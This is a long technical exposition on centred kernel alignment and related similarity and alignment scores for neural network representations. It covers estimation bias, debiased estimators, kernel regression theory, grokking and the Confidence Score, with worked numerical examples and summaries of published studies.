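Yamins and Nayebi correct RSA by counting each distinct feature once and scaling it to length one, which gives matching networks a score of 1. This requires knowing the distinct features, and it discards how strongly the network represents each of them. That strength sometimes matters because a feature with many copies has a larger eigenvalue, so a new readout trained by gradient descent learns a target along it sooner.

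Some differences between representations affect CKA but not indexes based on nearest neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) considers two representations in which ranking all pairs of inputs by distance gives the same order. Every input has the same nearest neighbours in both, but CKA can still fall below a chosen threshold because it depends on how large the distances are.

The two kinds of index sometimes agree in practice. In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) gave the language model DeepSeek-V3 sentences from novels and their translations. For each sentence, they found its nearest neighbour in one language's representation and looked up how that neighbour ranked in the other's. The two languages' representations predicted each other best in the central layers. CKA and a simpler count of shared neighbours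 gave qualitatively similar results, though Acevedo and colleagues note some limitations of both. For example, in synthetic data where one representation was a noisy transformation of another, the original predicted the transformed version better than the reverse, but a symmetric score such as CKA cannot show this difference.

### Labels in place of the second network

When the second Gram matrix is yyᵀ, the average over targets largely disappears from the numerator of CKA, leaving yᵀKy, because only the component of a random target along y contributes. The denominator still contains ‖K‖_F, the root-mean-square length of the layer's readouts over random targets. Variance that is useful for other targets, or for none, therefore lowers the score, and most of the misleadingly low values that occur when comparing networks also occur when comparing a network with labels.

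For example, suppose a share q of the inputs lies far from the rest in one direction and accounts for nearly all the variance. By the formula of Davari and colleagues, CKA with balanced two-class labels can then be at most about q/(1 − q), however accurate the readout is. This limit is 0.01 when q is 1 per cent and 0.11 when q is 10 per cent. Recomputing CKA without the inputs with the largest activations would reveal the problem.

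The effect of moving a whole class depends on the number of classes. With two classes, moving one far from the other raises CKA with the labels towards 1. With ten classes under neural collapse, CKA with the one-hot labels starts at 1, and moving one class very far away lowers it to 0.33, even if every boundary between classes and every margin stays the same.

Duplicating neurons also changes the score. A layer with neurons y and z, where z is unrelated to the label, scores 0.71. Having ten copies of z instead of one lowers the score to 0.10, while having ten copies of y and one of z raises it to 0.995. The label can be read exactly from the layer in all three cases.

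Misleadingly high scores are much less of a problem when comparing a layer with labels than when comparing two layers. Two layers can have a CKA near 1 because they share a few outliers or because both resemble the raw inputs, even if neither contains the label. With labels as the second matrix, the best readout's squared error is at most 1 − ρ, by the earlier bound, so pushing the score towards 1 also makes the labels readable on the inputs used to compute it.

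A layer can still score highly because of the raw inputs rather than training. If the inputs form the wide rectangle of the earlier sections, an untrained layer that only rotates them scores 0.97 with the left–right labels. The labels are easy to read from this layer, but not because of training, so the score needs to be compared with the scores of the untrained network and the raw inputs. Cui and colleagues' correction would be unsuitable here because the layer's Gram matrix equals that of the inputs, and subtracting the best-fitting multiple of the input matrix would leave nothing to score.

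The score is likewise insensitive to small components. Suppose half of a target's variance lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 100 and half along one with eigenvalue 1. The score is 0.505, and the best readout recovers the target exactly. Deleting the smaller component lowers the score only to 0.500, but the best readout then misses half of the target's variance.

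## Estimation error from limited inputs and neurons

The examples so far took the Gram matrix as given, but in practice it is computed from a limited sample of inputs, and the score would change with a different sample. The resulting error is partly random and partly systematic, because the ordinary CKA estimate is too high for unrelated representations when the sample is small.

The cause is the diagonal of the Gram matrix, whose entries compare each input with itself. An input resembles itself in every representation, so the diagonals of two Gram matrices match even if nothing else does. Suppose two layers have p_a and p_b neurons, and all activations are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Divide each Gram matrix by its layer's number of neurons. The diagonal entries are then close to 1, and the others scatter around zero with a variance of 1/p_a or 1/p_b. In the numerator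 of CKA, the m diagonal products add up to about m, while the other products cancel on average. The squared norms are about m + m²/p_a and m + m²/p_b, so

CKA ≈ 1/√((1 + m/p_a)(1 + m/p_b)).

If the layers become wider while m stays fixed, both Gram matrices approach multiples of the identity matrix and CKA approaches 1.

Comparing such a layer with labels does less damage. The centred identity matrix has m − 1 equal eigenvalues, so by the earlier rule for equal eigenvalues, any two-class labels score 1/√(m − 1). With C equally large classes and one-hot labels, the limit is √((C − 1)/(m − 1)). For 100 inputs and random activations, the approximate scores are:

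| Neurons per layer | Another random layer | Two classes | Ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

A score of 0.29 with the labels of ten classes could therefore come from a layer that contains no information about them.

### The score expected by chance

Real layers are not random noise, but shuffling gives a chance level for them too. Keep the Gram matrix K, reassign the labels to the inputs at random, and average CKA over all possible reassignments. Shuffling does not change the norm of the centred label matrix L. Averaged over all shufflings, L becomes a multiple of the centring matrix H, and the average score is exactly

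√(D_K D_L)/(m − 1),

where D_K and D_L are the participation ratios of the two centred matrices. D_L is 1 for two classes and C − 1 for C equally large classes. The same formula applies when L comes from another layer.

The chance level can change during training because it depends on the layer's effective rank. If D_K falls from 50 to 5 on 100 inputs from ten classes, the chance level falls from 0.21 to 0.07. If CKA with the labels rises from 0.25 to 0.35 over the same period, its excess over chance grows from 0.04 to 0.28, so the bias hides most of the increase in alignment.

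### Removing the diagonal

Song, Smola and colleagues (2007), in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*, derived an unbiased estimator of HSIC, the numerator of CKA before normalisation. They wanted to select input features by their dependence on the labels. If K̃ and L̃ are the uncentred Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, the estimator is

h(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((m − 1)(m − 2)) − 2·1ᵀK̃L̃1/(m − 2)] / (m(m − 3)).

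The second and third terms do the centring. Together, the three terms average only over combinations of different inputs, so no input meets itself. It takes at least four inputs. The debiased CKA is

h(K, L)/√(h(K, K)·h(L, L)),

which lies between −1 and 1.

The wide rectangle of the first section has just enough inputs to show the effect:

| Target | Ordinary CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Left–right | 0.97 | 0.97 |
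| Up–down | 0.24 | −0.28 |
| Diagonal | 0 | −0.69 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0 |

Shuffling two labels of each kind among four inputs produces these three targets equally often, ignoring sign swaps, so the last row gives the chance level. Ordinary CKA is never negative, so its average is above zero unless every score is zero. The debiased score averages exactly zero over all shufflings. A negative debiased score means the target fits the kernel less well than a random target does on average. Such a target can still have an exact readout, as the up–down target does.

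Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed how much the correction matters when features outnumber inputs. They compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 features with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 features. Ordinary CKA rose steeply with the number of features, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. By the formula above, ordinary CKA should rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. It would approach 1 only if both matrices had far more features than inputs.

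They then compared two convolutional networks with brain scans of three people who had seen the same 720 images. As a control, they shuffled the scans to break their match with the images. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the matched data than for the shuffled data. Debiased CKA was about zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the matched data in several brain regions. Only the debiased scores reproduced the known pattern in which early visual regions resemble early network layers and later regions resemble later layers. With recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, debiased CKA showed no similarity, although ordinary CKA was well above zero.

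By the chance-level formula, the average shuffled score for ordinary CKA depends only on the eigenvalues of the two Gram matrices, which shuffling leaves unchanged. Brain data and random noise have different eigenvalues, so their shuffled scores differ too. This allows a simpler explanation than Murphy and colleagues' suggestion that ordinary CKA responds partly to a general structure of brain activity that survives shuffling.

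### Neurons as a second sample

An electrode array records only some of a brain region's neurons, and researchers sometimes use only some of a network layer's neurons to save computation. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that sampling only some neurons makes debiased CKA too low. The denominator compares each representation with itself, so it includes products in which the same neuron appears twice. These products inflate the denominator, while the numerator, which pairs neurons from different representations, stays unbiased.

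If all neurons have equal variance, the debiased score is on average about

CKA / √((1 + (γ_a − 1)/p_a)(1 + (γ_b − 1)/p_b)),

where CKA is the value for the complete populations and γ_a and γ_b are their participation ratios. Two perfectly aligned populations with γ = 300 would score only 0.40 if the sample contained 200 neurons from each. When the second matrix comes from labels, only one of the two factors applies, and the same layer would keep 63 per cent of its true score.

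Their correction leaves out every product of a neuron with itself, just as Song and colleagues left out every comparison of an input with itself. To test it, Chun and colleagues split the electrodes in one region of a monkey's visual cortex into two groups, which should have a CKA of about 1. The older estimators gave much lower values that depended on the number of electrodes, while the new one came close to 1 even with few electrodes. Between two monkeys, the new estimator gave about 0.6 for the early visual area V1, 0.45 for the intermediate area V4 and 0.3 for the later area IT.

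They also dispute Murphy and colleagues' conclusion that the 2007 estimator removes the dependence on the number of features. The remaining bias multiplies the true value, so it does not show up when that value is zero, as it is for unrelated random matrices.

The true value of CKA depends on whether the inputs or the neurons are treated as a sample from a larger population. Two independent random matrices with 100 inputs and 100 neurons each have an ordinary CKA of about 0.5. This score falls toward 0 as inputs are added with the neurons fixed, but rises toward 1 as random neurons are added with the inputs fixed, because both Gram matrices then approach the identity. The neuron correction is for studies that use some neurons to draw conclusions about a larger population. A study of one particular layer that records all its neurons has sampled only inputs, so it does not need the correction.

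Sampling also distorts the participation ratio. According to *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025), the main error of the usual estimate is about −γ(γ − 1)(1/m + 1/p) when all inputs and all neurons have activations of similar size. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, a true value of 50 would be estimated as about 45. Using the uncorrected estimate in the formula of Chun and colleagues would therefore understate the bias. The chance-level formula does not have this problem because it describes the sample itself.

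### A distance with an unbiased estimator

An estimate of CKA is still biased after each of its terms is corrected for bias, because dividing and taking square roots introduce new bias. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) proved in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased in general. Their proof concerns sampled neurons, but the argument also works for sampled inputs.

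Suppose, for example, that a neuron is active and the label is 1 with probability p, that the neuron is silent and the label is 1 with probability ½ − p, and that the neuron is silent and the label is 0 with probability ½. CKA for a single neuron is its squared correlation with the label, which here equals p/(1 − p). The probability of any sample of m inputs is a product of m factors, each equal to p, ½ − p or ½. The average estimate from any rule is therefore a polynomial in p. Since p/(1 − p) is not a polynomial, no rule can be right on average over a range of p.

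Xiong and colleagues therefore study the distance between the two centred kernels instead of the angle. Its square is

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2·HSIC(K, L).

Each term has an unbiased estimator, and adding or subtracting unbiased estimates introduces no bias. They also bound the variance of the estimate by

C·(CKD²·ε + ε²), with ε = 1/m + 1/p_a + 1/p_b.

The constant C depends on how extreme the activations of individual neurons can be. The rate does not depend on the dimension of the inputs, so comparing two networks on photographs does not necessarily require more inputs than comparing them on simpler data. Estimating a neuron's response to every possible input is much harder because the number of inputs required grows exponentially with their dimension.

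The bound also implies that adding inputs helps little when too few neurons are sampled. With 10,000 inputs and 100 neurons from each network, ε is 0.0201, and even unlimited inputs would only lower it to 0.02. Sampling 1,000 neurons from each network instead lowers it to 0.0021. Xiong and colleagues therefore advise sampling about as many neurons as inputs. Measurements on convolutional networks and on recordings from two monkeys followed the predicted rate, but the variance of CKA depended on the setting in ways the theory did not capture. When Xiong and colleagues ranked pairs among four networks and six brain recordings by similarity, the distance recovered the correct order better than CKA did, particularly from small samples. They attribute this to the denominator of CKA, which adds quantities to estimate.

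The distance lacks CKA's fixed scale, because it has no upper limit and changes when all activations grow. If a layer's kernel is c times the target kernel, CKA is 1 for every positive c, but the squared distance, in units of the target kernel's squared norm, is 0 at c = 1 and 9,801 at c = 100. Baratin and colleagues found that kernels often grow a great deal during training, so the distance from the target kernel could increase even as CKA approached 1. Normalising the kernels first would restore the fixed scale, but estimating their norms would bring back the bias. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and do not recommend the distance as a general replacement for CKA.

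### How many inputs are enough

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) measured how CKA between 64 vision models changed as the sample grew from 1 to 40 images for each of the thousand ImageNet classes. Linear CKA had stabilised by 10,000 images, and CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel by 30,000. The study then drew 500 random subsets for pairs among six models. Linear CKA varied little between subsets of 10,000 images, and the Gaussian version varied slightly more even with subsets of 30,000.

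These figures may not apply to other data sets or to comparisons with labels, but the bias, at least, is easy to check in each case. With 1,000 inputs from ten classes, the chance level is 0.013 for comparing the labels with a layer that has a participation ratio of 20, and 0.20 for comparing two layers that each have a participation ratio of 200. A sample large enough to compare a layer with labels may therefore be far too small to compare two high-dimensional layers without a correction. With 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 and 2,048 neurons, *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports that debiased CKA was at most 0.00054 for shuffled pairs.

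More inputs cannot remove real differences between networks, and some of these come from the amount and quality of the training data. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical networks on independent data sets. For linear networks with one hidden layer, they derived the correlation between the two learned representations, each of which varies along a single direction. If α is the number of training examples per input dimension and s is the signal-to-noise ratio of the labels, the correlation is

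s/(s + 1/(α − 1)) for α > 1, and αs/(s + 1/(1 − α)) for α < 1.

CKA would be the square of this. For s = 5, it is 0.13 at α = 0.5, falls to 0 at α = 1, and rises to 0.69 at α = 2 and 0.96 at α = 10. The minimum is at the interpolation threshold, where the network has just enough freedom to fit its noisy training labels exactly.

Umar and Laio consider CKA unsuitable for curved representations, so they used a measure based on nearest neighbours. In nonlinear networks, including convolutional networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10, similarity again increased with cleaner labels and had a minimum near the threshold. Testing one pair of networks on more images would measure their similarity more precisely, but measuring how much similarity varies with the training data requires further training runs.

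### Estimating an alignment curve

Tracking debiased CKA with the labels during training still requires held-out inputs, because removing the diagonal does not remove the kernel's dependence on the training labels. *MIRCID* (2026), a study of drug mechanisms, computes debiased CKA on held-out samples and takes the widths of its Gaussian kernels from the training data.

If every checkpoint uses the same inputs, as in the measuring procedure described earlier, part of the sampling error cancels in the difference between two scores. Each checkpoint should have its own shuffled-label baseline, because the chance level changes with the layer's participation ratio. The formula gives the average shuffled score, and about a thousand random shuffles show how much scores vary around it. A score above nearly all the shuffled scores is evidence that the representation is related to the labels, but an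 untrained network may also score this high if the labels are related to the raw inputs.

The usual bootstrap for confidence intervals draws m inputs from the sample with replacement, so some inputs appear more than once. Two copies of an input produce off-diagonal entries that compare the input with itself. A bootstrap sample contains m − 1 such entries on average, almost as many as there are on the diagonal, so setting the diagonal to zero no longer removes the bias.

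Drawing random halves of the held-out inputs without replacement avoids duplicate inputs. For a reasonably large sample, the standard deviation of the scores across halves estimates the standard error of the full-sample score. Scoring two checkpoints on the same halves gives a standard error for the change in score between them. These approximations can fail when scores are close to the chance level, where a shuffling test is safer. Xiong and colleagues similarly recommend the bootstrap for their distance in general, but a permutation test when the distance may be zero.

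## Whether rising alignment goes with better generalisation

Even when a rise in alignment is measured well, it may not show whether the network predicts new inputs better. For a fixed kernel, there is a theory of the expected test error, but that error depends on more than the alignment score. For kernels that change during training, the evidence is mixed and comes mainly from experiments.

### Test error of a fixed kernel

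Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived the average test error of kernel ridge regression after training on P random examples. Let λᵢ now be an eigenvalue of the kernel over the whole input distribution (roughly, a Gram matrix eigenvalue divided by the number of inputs), and let cᵢ be the share of the target along the matching eigenfunction. If the labels contain no noise, the squared error, as a fraction of the error from always predicting zero, is

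Σ cᵢEᵢ, with Eᵢ = [κ/(κ + Pλᵢ)]² / (1 − γ).

The number κ solves κ = r + Σ κλᵢ/(κ + Pλᵢ), where r is the ridge penalty, and γ = Σ Pλᵢ²/(κ + Pλᵢ)². Roughly, κ acts like a threshold, in that the regression recovers the target's components along eigenfunctions with Pλᵢ much larger than κ and misses those with Pλᵢ much smaller.

Since Eᵢ is smaller for larger eigenvalues, the error is low when the leading eigenfunctions contain most of the target. Canatar and colleagues describe this with the cumulative power curve,

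C(k) = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k,

which is the share of the target that lies along the first k eigenfunctions. They proved that if one target's curve is above another's at every k, regression with the same kernel has a lower relative error on the first target for any number of examples.

One test used the tangent kernel of a very wide network on two tasks, telling MNIST zeros from ones and eights from nines. The eigenvalues were almost the same for both tasks, but the curve rose faster for zeros and ones, and that task needed fewer examples. The formula closely matched the measured errors in this test and for Gaussian kernels on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

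If one curve is above the other everywhere, KTA ranks the two targets in the same order, because its numerator Σ λᵢcᵢ also favours the leading eigenfunctions. But curves can cross. Suppose a kernel has one eigenvalue of 1, ten of 0.1 and a thousand of 0.001. A "mixed" target lies half along the strongest eigenfunction and half along the thousand weakest. A "middle" target lies entirely along the ten in between. Without a ridge penalty, the formula gives:

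| | Mixed target | Middle target |
|---|---|---|
| KTA | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Relative error, 5 examples | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Relative error, 100 examples | 0.50 | 0.01 |

With five examples, the regression learns much of the strongest eigenfunction but little else, so the mixed target has the lower error. With 100 examples, it also learns the ten middle eigenfunctions but still misses the half of the mixed target that lies along the weakest ones, so the mixed target has the higher error. KTA therefore ranks the targets correctly for five examples but not for 100.

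The cumulative power curve is also not enough to compare different kernels, such as those at two checkpoints of a network. Canatar and colleagues point out that the eigenvalues are needed too. In the earlier example, where the target lies along the top eigenfunction, with eigenvalue 10, the curve is 1 from the start whatever the other 99 eigenvalues are. With 20 training examples, however, the relative error is 0.11 if those 99 eigenvalues are all 1 and 0.38 if they are all 3. KTA does reflect this difference.

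Neither the curve nor KTA accounts for the number of examples or the noise in the labels. If a kernel has 100 equal eigenvalues and no others, every target it can express has a KTA of 0.1. If the noise variance is a tenth of the target's variance and there is no ridge penalty, the relative error is 0.6 with 50 examples, 1.0 with 90 and 0.1 with 200. The error peaks near 100 examples, where the regression has just enough degrees of freedom to fit the noise exactly, but a suitable ridge penalty removes the peak.

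The theory also assumes that the kernel does not depend on the training labels, which is not true of a trained network.

### Ranking tasks by their initial alignment

Before training, the kernel is independent of the labels, and its alignment can help predict which tasks will be difficult for a network to learn. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) kept the images of CIFAR-10 but relabelled them with the sign of one eigenfunction of the network's initial tangent kernel. They then trained both the network and its linear approximation, which learns with that kernel held fixed.

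For both, validation accuracy fell as the eigenvalue of the chosen eigenfunction decreased. A ResNet-18 also took more steps to fit the labels, and its weights moved further. In a second set of tasks, where a flat boundary in the space of images separated the classes, convolutional networks again did better on boundaries with higher initial alignment.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the unnormalised score Σ λᵢcᵢ, which ranks targets in the same order as KTA if the kernel is the same. They justify it as a stand-in for Σ cᵢ/λᵢ, the squared length of the weights needed to fit a target of variance 1, which appears in error bounds for kernel methods. The two are related by the inequality

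Σ cᵢ/λᵢ ≥ 1/Σ λᵢcᵢ.

Low alignment therefore implies large weights, but the weights can still be large when alignment is high. For the middle target above, the inequality gives a minimum of 10, which is also the actual value. For the mixed target, it gives a minimum of 2, but the actual value is about 500.

These experiments compare different tasks for one initial kernel, so they do not show that a network generalises better when its alignment on a single task increases.

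### Predictors built from trained kernels

In *Properties of the After Kernel*, Long (2021) trained small networks to separate two classes of images, took the tangent kernel at several points between 0 and 200 epochs, and fitted an SVM with each kernel. The kernel improved greatly within a few epochs for fully connected networks on MNIST digits and for a convolutional network on cats and dogs. For convolutional networks on MNIST, the initial kernel was already good, so it had little room to improve.

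For much of training, the SVM had a considerably lower test error than the network that supplied its kernel, though the network eventually matched it. A kernel can therefore become useful well before the network itself reaches similar accuracy.

The SVM and the network can have similar final error rates without making the same predictions. In another experiment, on threes and eights, the SVM had the lower test error, although the network fitted the training data almost perfectly. Atanasov and colleagues had compared the predictions directly and found close agreement when the inputs were whitened.

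Long also compared learning rates, stopping each network once it had fitted the training data to the same level. Larger learning rates generally produced better kernels. Jiang and colleagues found that larger learning rates raise KTA, but they used different networks, and Long did not measure alignment with the labels, so the two studies don't establish that the better kernels were more aligned.

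An SVM using the last hidden layer's kernel was usually almost as accurate as one using the tangent kernel, but the tangent kernel was substantially better for a convolutional network on fives and sixes.

### When changes in the kernel do harm

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that linear approximations of the networks generalised much better than the networks themselves on the tasks built from eigenfunctions. They attribute the networks' overfitting mostly to the change in the tangent kernel during training. The kernel turned mainly along a single axis, which helped the network fit the training labels quickly but, on some tasks, made generalisation worse than it would have been with a fixed kernel.

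The initial kernel's eigenfunctions define the labels in these tasks, which could favour that kernel. But Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also used the initial kernel to choose the flat boundaries, and on those tasks the networks did better than their linear approximations. They conclude that the advantage depends on the architecture, the size of the data set and the task.

The harm may arise because the kernel adapts to the labels of a limited sample, as the reweighted kernels of 2001 did. More data of the same kind would help in that case, but not with the digit codes in Nam and colleagues' training images, which misled the rich network but not the lazy one.

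Alignment can also vary between networks that generalise about equally well. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou and colleagues repeated an experiment with two-layer networks at five degrees of richness. Test accuracy was nearly the same for all five, but the hidden layer's alignment with the labels differed and was sometimes higher in a less rich network than in a richer one.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data almost perfectly long before its test accuracy rises from near chance. The training loss does not predict this rise, so a score that changed during the delay would be useful.

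Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay as a late change from lazy to rich training. The network first fits the labels with roughly its initial tangent kernel, and only later learns features that generalise. They expect a delay under three conditions:

- The labels align poorly with the top eigenvectors of the initial tangent kernel.
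- The training set is large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that test loss follows training loss throughout.
- Training starts in the lazy regime.

The formula of Canatar and colleagues illustrates the effect. If the initial kernel has 100 equal eigenvalues and the target lies along one eigenfunction, regression on 50 noise-free examples with no penalty fits the training labels exactly but has a relative test error of 0.5. If the target's eigenvalue then grows a hundredfold, the training error stays at zero, the test error drops to 0.0002, and KTA rises from 0.10 to 0.995. This assumes that the kernel improves over the whole input distribution, not just on the training inputs.

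Kumar and colleagues found a steady rise in the tangent kernel's alignment in their main model, a two-layer network learning a polynomial. They also give evidence from MNIST and one-layer transformers that the degree of laziness controls grokking. According to *Position* (2025), the delay in generalisation disappears if training is made rich from the start by scaling down the initial weights or the network's output, or by scaling up the targets. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) mathematically analyses a fast stage of training that ends near the lazy solution and a second stage in which the weights drift slowly through other solutions that fit the training data until they approach the rich one. Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, can trigger or speed up this second stage.

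Chou and colleagues dispute that the representation stays the same during the delay. They studied grokking in three tasks: adding numbers modulo 113, composing permutations of five objects, and finding the parity of three unknown bits out of 40. They divided the network into a representation (everything up to the last hidden layer) and a readout (the final linear layer).

They measured the representation's progress by its critical dimension, which is roughly the smallest number of dimensions onto which one can project the activations at random and still have an even chance of separating the classes with a flat boundary. The critical dimension fell throughout training. Before test accuracy began to rise, it had already gone through 20 to 80 per cent of its total fall when measured on training inputs, and 5 to 50 per cent when measured on test inputs.

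On this account, the readout learns faster than the representation and settles on a solution that works only for the training inputs. The measurements contradict a strict version of the lazy-to-rich explanation, in which features do not change before test accuracy rises, but they are compatible with a looser version, in which features change slowly at first and affect accuracy mainly later.

In the permutation task, the last hidden layer's alignment was higher on training inputs than on test inputs. This gap was largest at about the time training accuracy reached its maximum, and it shrank towards zero as test accuracy rose. The gap was much smaller in networks trained without a delay. Alignment measured only on training inputs would therefore have been high while test accuracy was near chance.

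Unlike in the polynomial model, alignment did not always rise steadily in these networks. But its changes on training and test inputs were strongly correlated in most settings, even where training and test accuracy moved in opposite directions. The direction of a change in alignment on the training inputs therefore helped predict the direction on test inputs, although the level of alignment on the training inputs was misleading.

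Test accuracy can rise late in training even if the representation has not improved steadily. In one known example of grokking on MNIST, the network starts with weights several times their usual size and trains on only 1,000 images. Chou and colleagues fitted a new linear readout to this network at successive checkpoints and found that the readout's accuracy fell during the delay before test accuracy rose. With normal initial weights and 10,000 images, both the delay and the fall disappeared.

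### The Confidence Score

Another score based on labels might be a better guide to accuracy than alignment. Hofer and v. Mohrenschildt (2026) argue in *The Confidence Score* that CKA is stricter than classification requires. A kernel scores 1 with two-class labels only if all inputs in a class are alike, but a classifier only needs inputs that are alike to belong to the same class.

Their example is a kernel that groups J inputs into pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 otherwise. Both members of a pair belong to the same class, so one can classify every input correctly from its partner's label. With two classes of equal size, CKA is 2/√(2J − 4), which is 0.58 for eight inputs and 0.04 for 1,000, and tends to zero as J grows.

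To compute the Confidence Score, one first divides each entry Kᵢⱼ by the square root of the product of the sums of rows i and j. This keeps inputs in dense regions from dominating. Setting the diagonal to zero then gives a matrix H. If G is the table of one-hot labels, each row of HG lists one input's total similarity to the other members of each class. The score is the cosine between HG and G:

CS = ⟨HG, G⟩_F / (√J ‖HG‖_F).

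It equals 1 for the kernel of pairs. Unlike CKA, it compares two tables with one column per class, so the members of a class need not resemble each other.

Hofer and v. Mohrenschildt used both scores to choose the width of a Gaussian kernel. They measured accuracy by predicting each input's label from all the others. Four of the data sets gave these results:

| Data set | Accuracy at highest CKA | Accuracy at highest Confidence Score | Best accuracy at any width |
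|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 77.1% | 89.3% | 89.9% |
| Lympho | 77.4% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| Sonar | 70.7% | 84.1% | 87.0% |
| Wine | 97.8% | 98.9% | 98.9% |

Using the Confidence Score also led to the better width in all ten parts of an MNIST sample. In a further test with Gaussian and other standard kernels, the score correlated more strongly with accuracy on all 15 data sets than CKA did. On artificial data with three clusters per class, a kernel trained to maximise CKA had a CKA of 0.283 and was 92.2 per cent accurate, while a kernel based on nearby points had a CKA of 0.190 but was 96.7 per cent accurate.

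These results are hard to reconcile with the correlations of 0.94 to 1.00 that Cortes and colleagues found between CKA and accuracy. Cortes and colleagues used other data sets and only six to eight widths on each, so CKA may predict accuracy well over some ranges of width and badly over others.

The accuracy test also favours local kernels, because each prediction can use the labels of all the other inputs. If only a random half of the inputs in the kernel of pairs had labels, about half of the unlabelled inputs would have a labelled partner, and guessing the rest would give an accuracy of about 75 per cent. With one label per class, the kernel would classify only two more inputs. The low CKA reflects this need for many labels, but the Confidence Score is still 1.

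Hofer and v. Mohrenschildt leave neural networks to future work. The Confidence Score cannot be computed from a hidden layer's centred Gram matrix, because every row sums to zero and the first step would divide by zero. The uncentred matrix of a ReLU layer avoids this because it has no negative entries, but the score then depends on where the origin is. For example, suppose one neuron is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, the classes are balanced, and a second neuron is constant. In a large sample, the score is 1 if the constant is 1 and 0.78 if it is 3, although a readout with an intercept predicts the class perfectly in both cases.

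### Readouts, few labels and transfer

Fitting a linear readout to the frozen representation and testing it on held-out inputs measures accuracy directly, and the result can disagree with alignment. In the network that Chou and colleagues trained on partly random labels, alignment fell along with test accuracy. Meanwhile, the accuracy of a newly fitted readout on clean labels levelled off and stayed above the network's own. The fall in alignment therefore did not mean that the representation had lost the information a readout needed. However, the representation's critical dimension rose, which suggests that the classes had become less robustly separable.

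Alignment requires no fitting and no choice of penalty, so it is convenient to compute at every checkpoint. The accuracy of a readout depends on both the penalty and the number of labels. Repeating the fit with different numbers of labels traces the learning curve that the theory of Canatar and colleagues describes. For the mixed and middle targets, fits with five and 100 examples would show that the order reverses, which a single alignment score cannot show.

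Transfer to a new task needs a separate test that uses the new task's labels. Chou and colleagues took networks trained to add two numbers modulo 113, froze them, and fitted a readout for subtraction. Late in training, networks that had gone through grokking did better on subtraction than networks that had learned addition without a delay. The two groups also differed in learning rate and output scale, so the delay itself may not be the cause.

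Perfect alignment with the addition labels would rule out this kind of transfer. CKA with the one-hot labels is 1 only if the representation maps all pairs of numbers with the same sum to a single point. The data set has 56 pairs for each sum, all with different differences. A readout for subtraction would have to output the same answer for all 56, so it could be right for at most one of them, an accuracy below 2 per cent.
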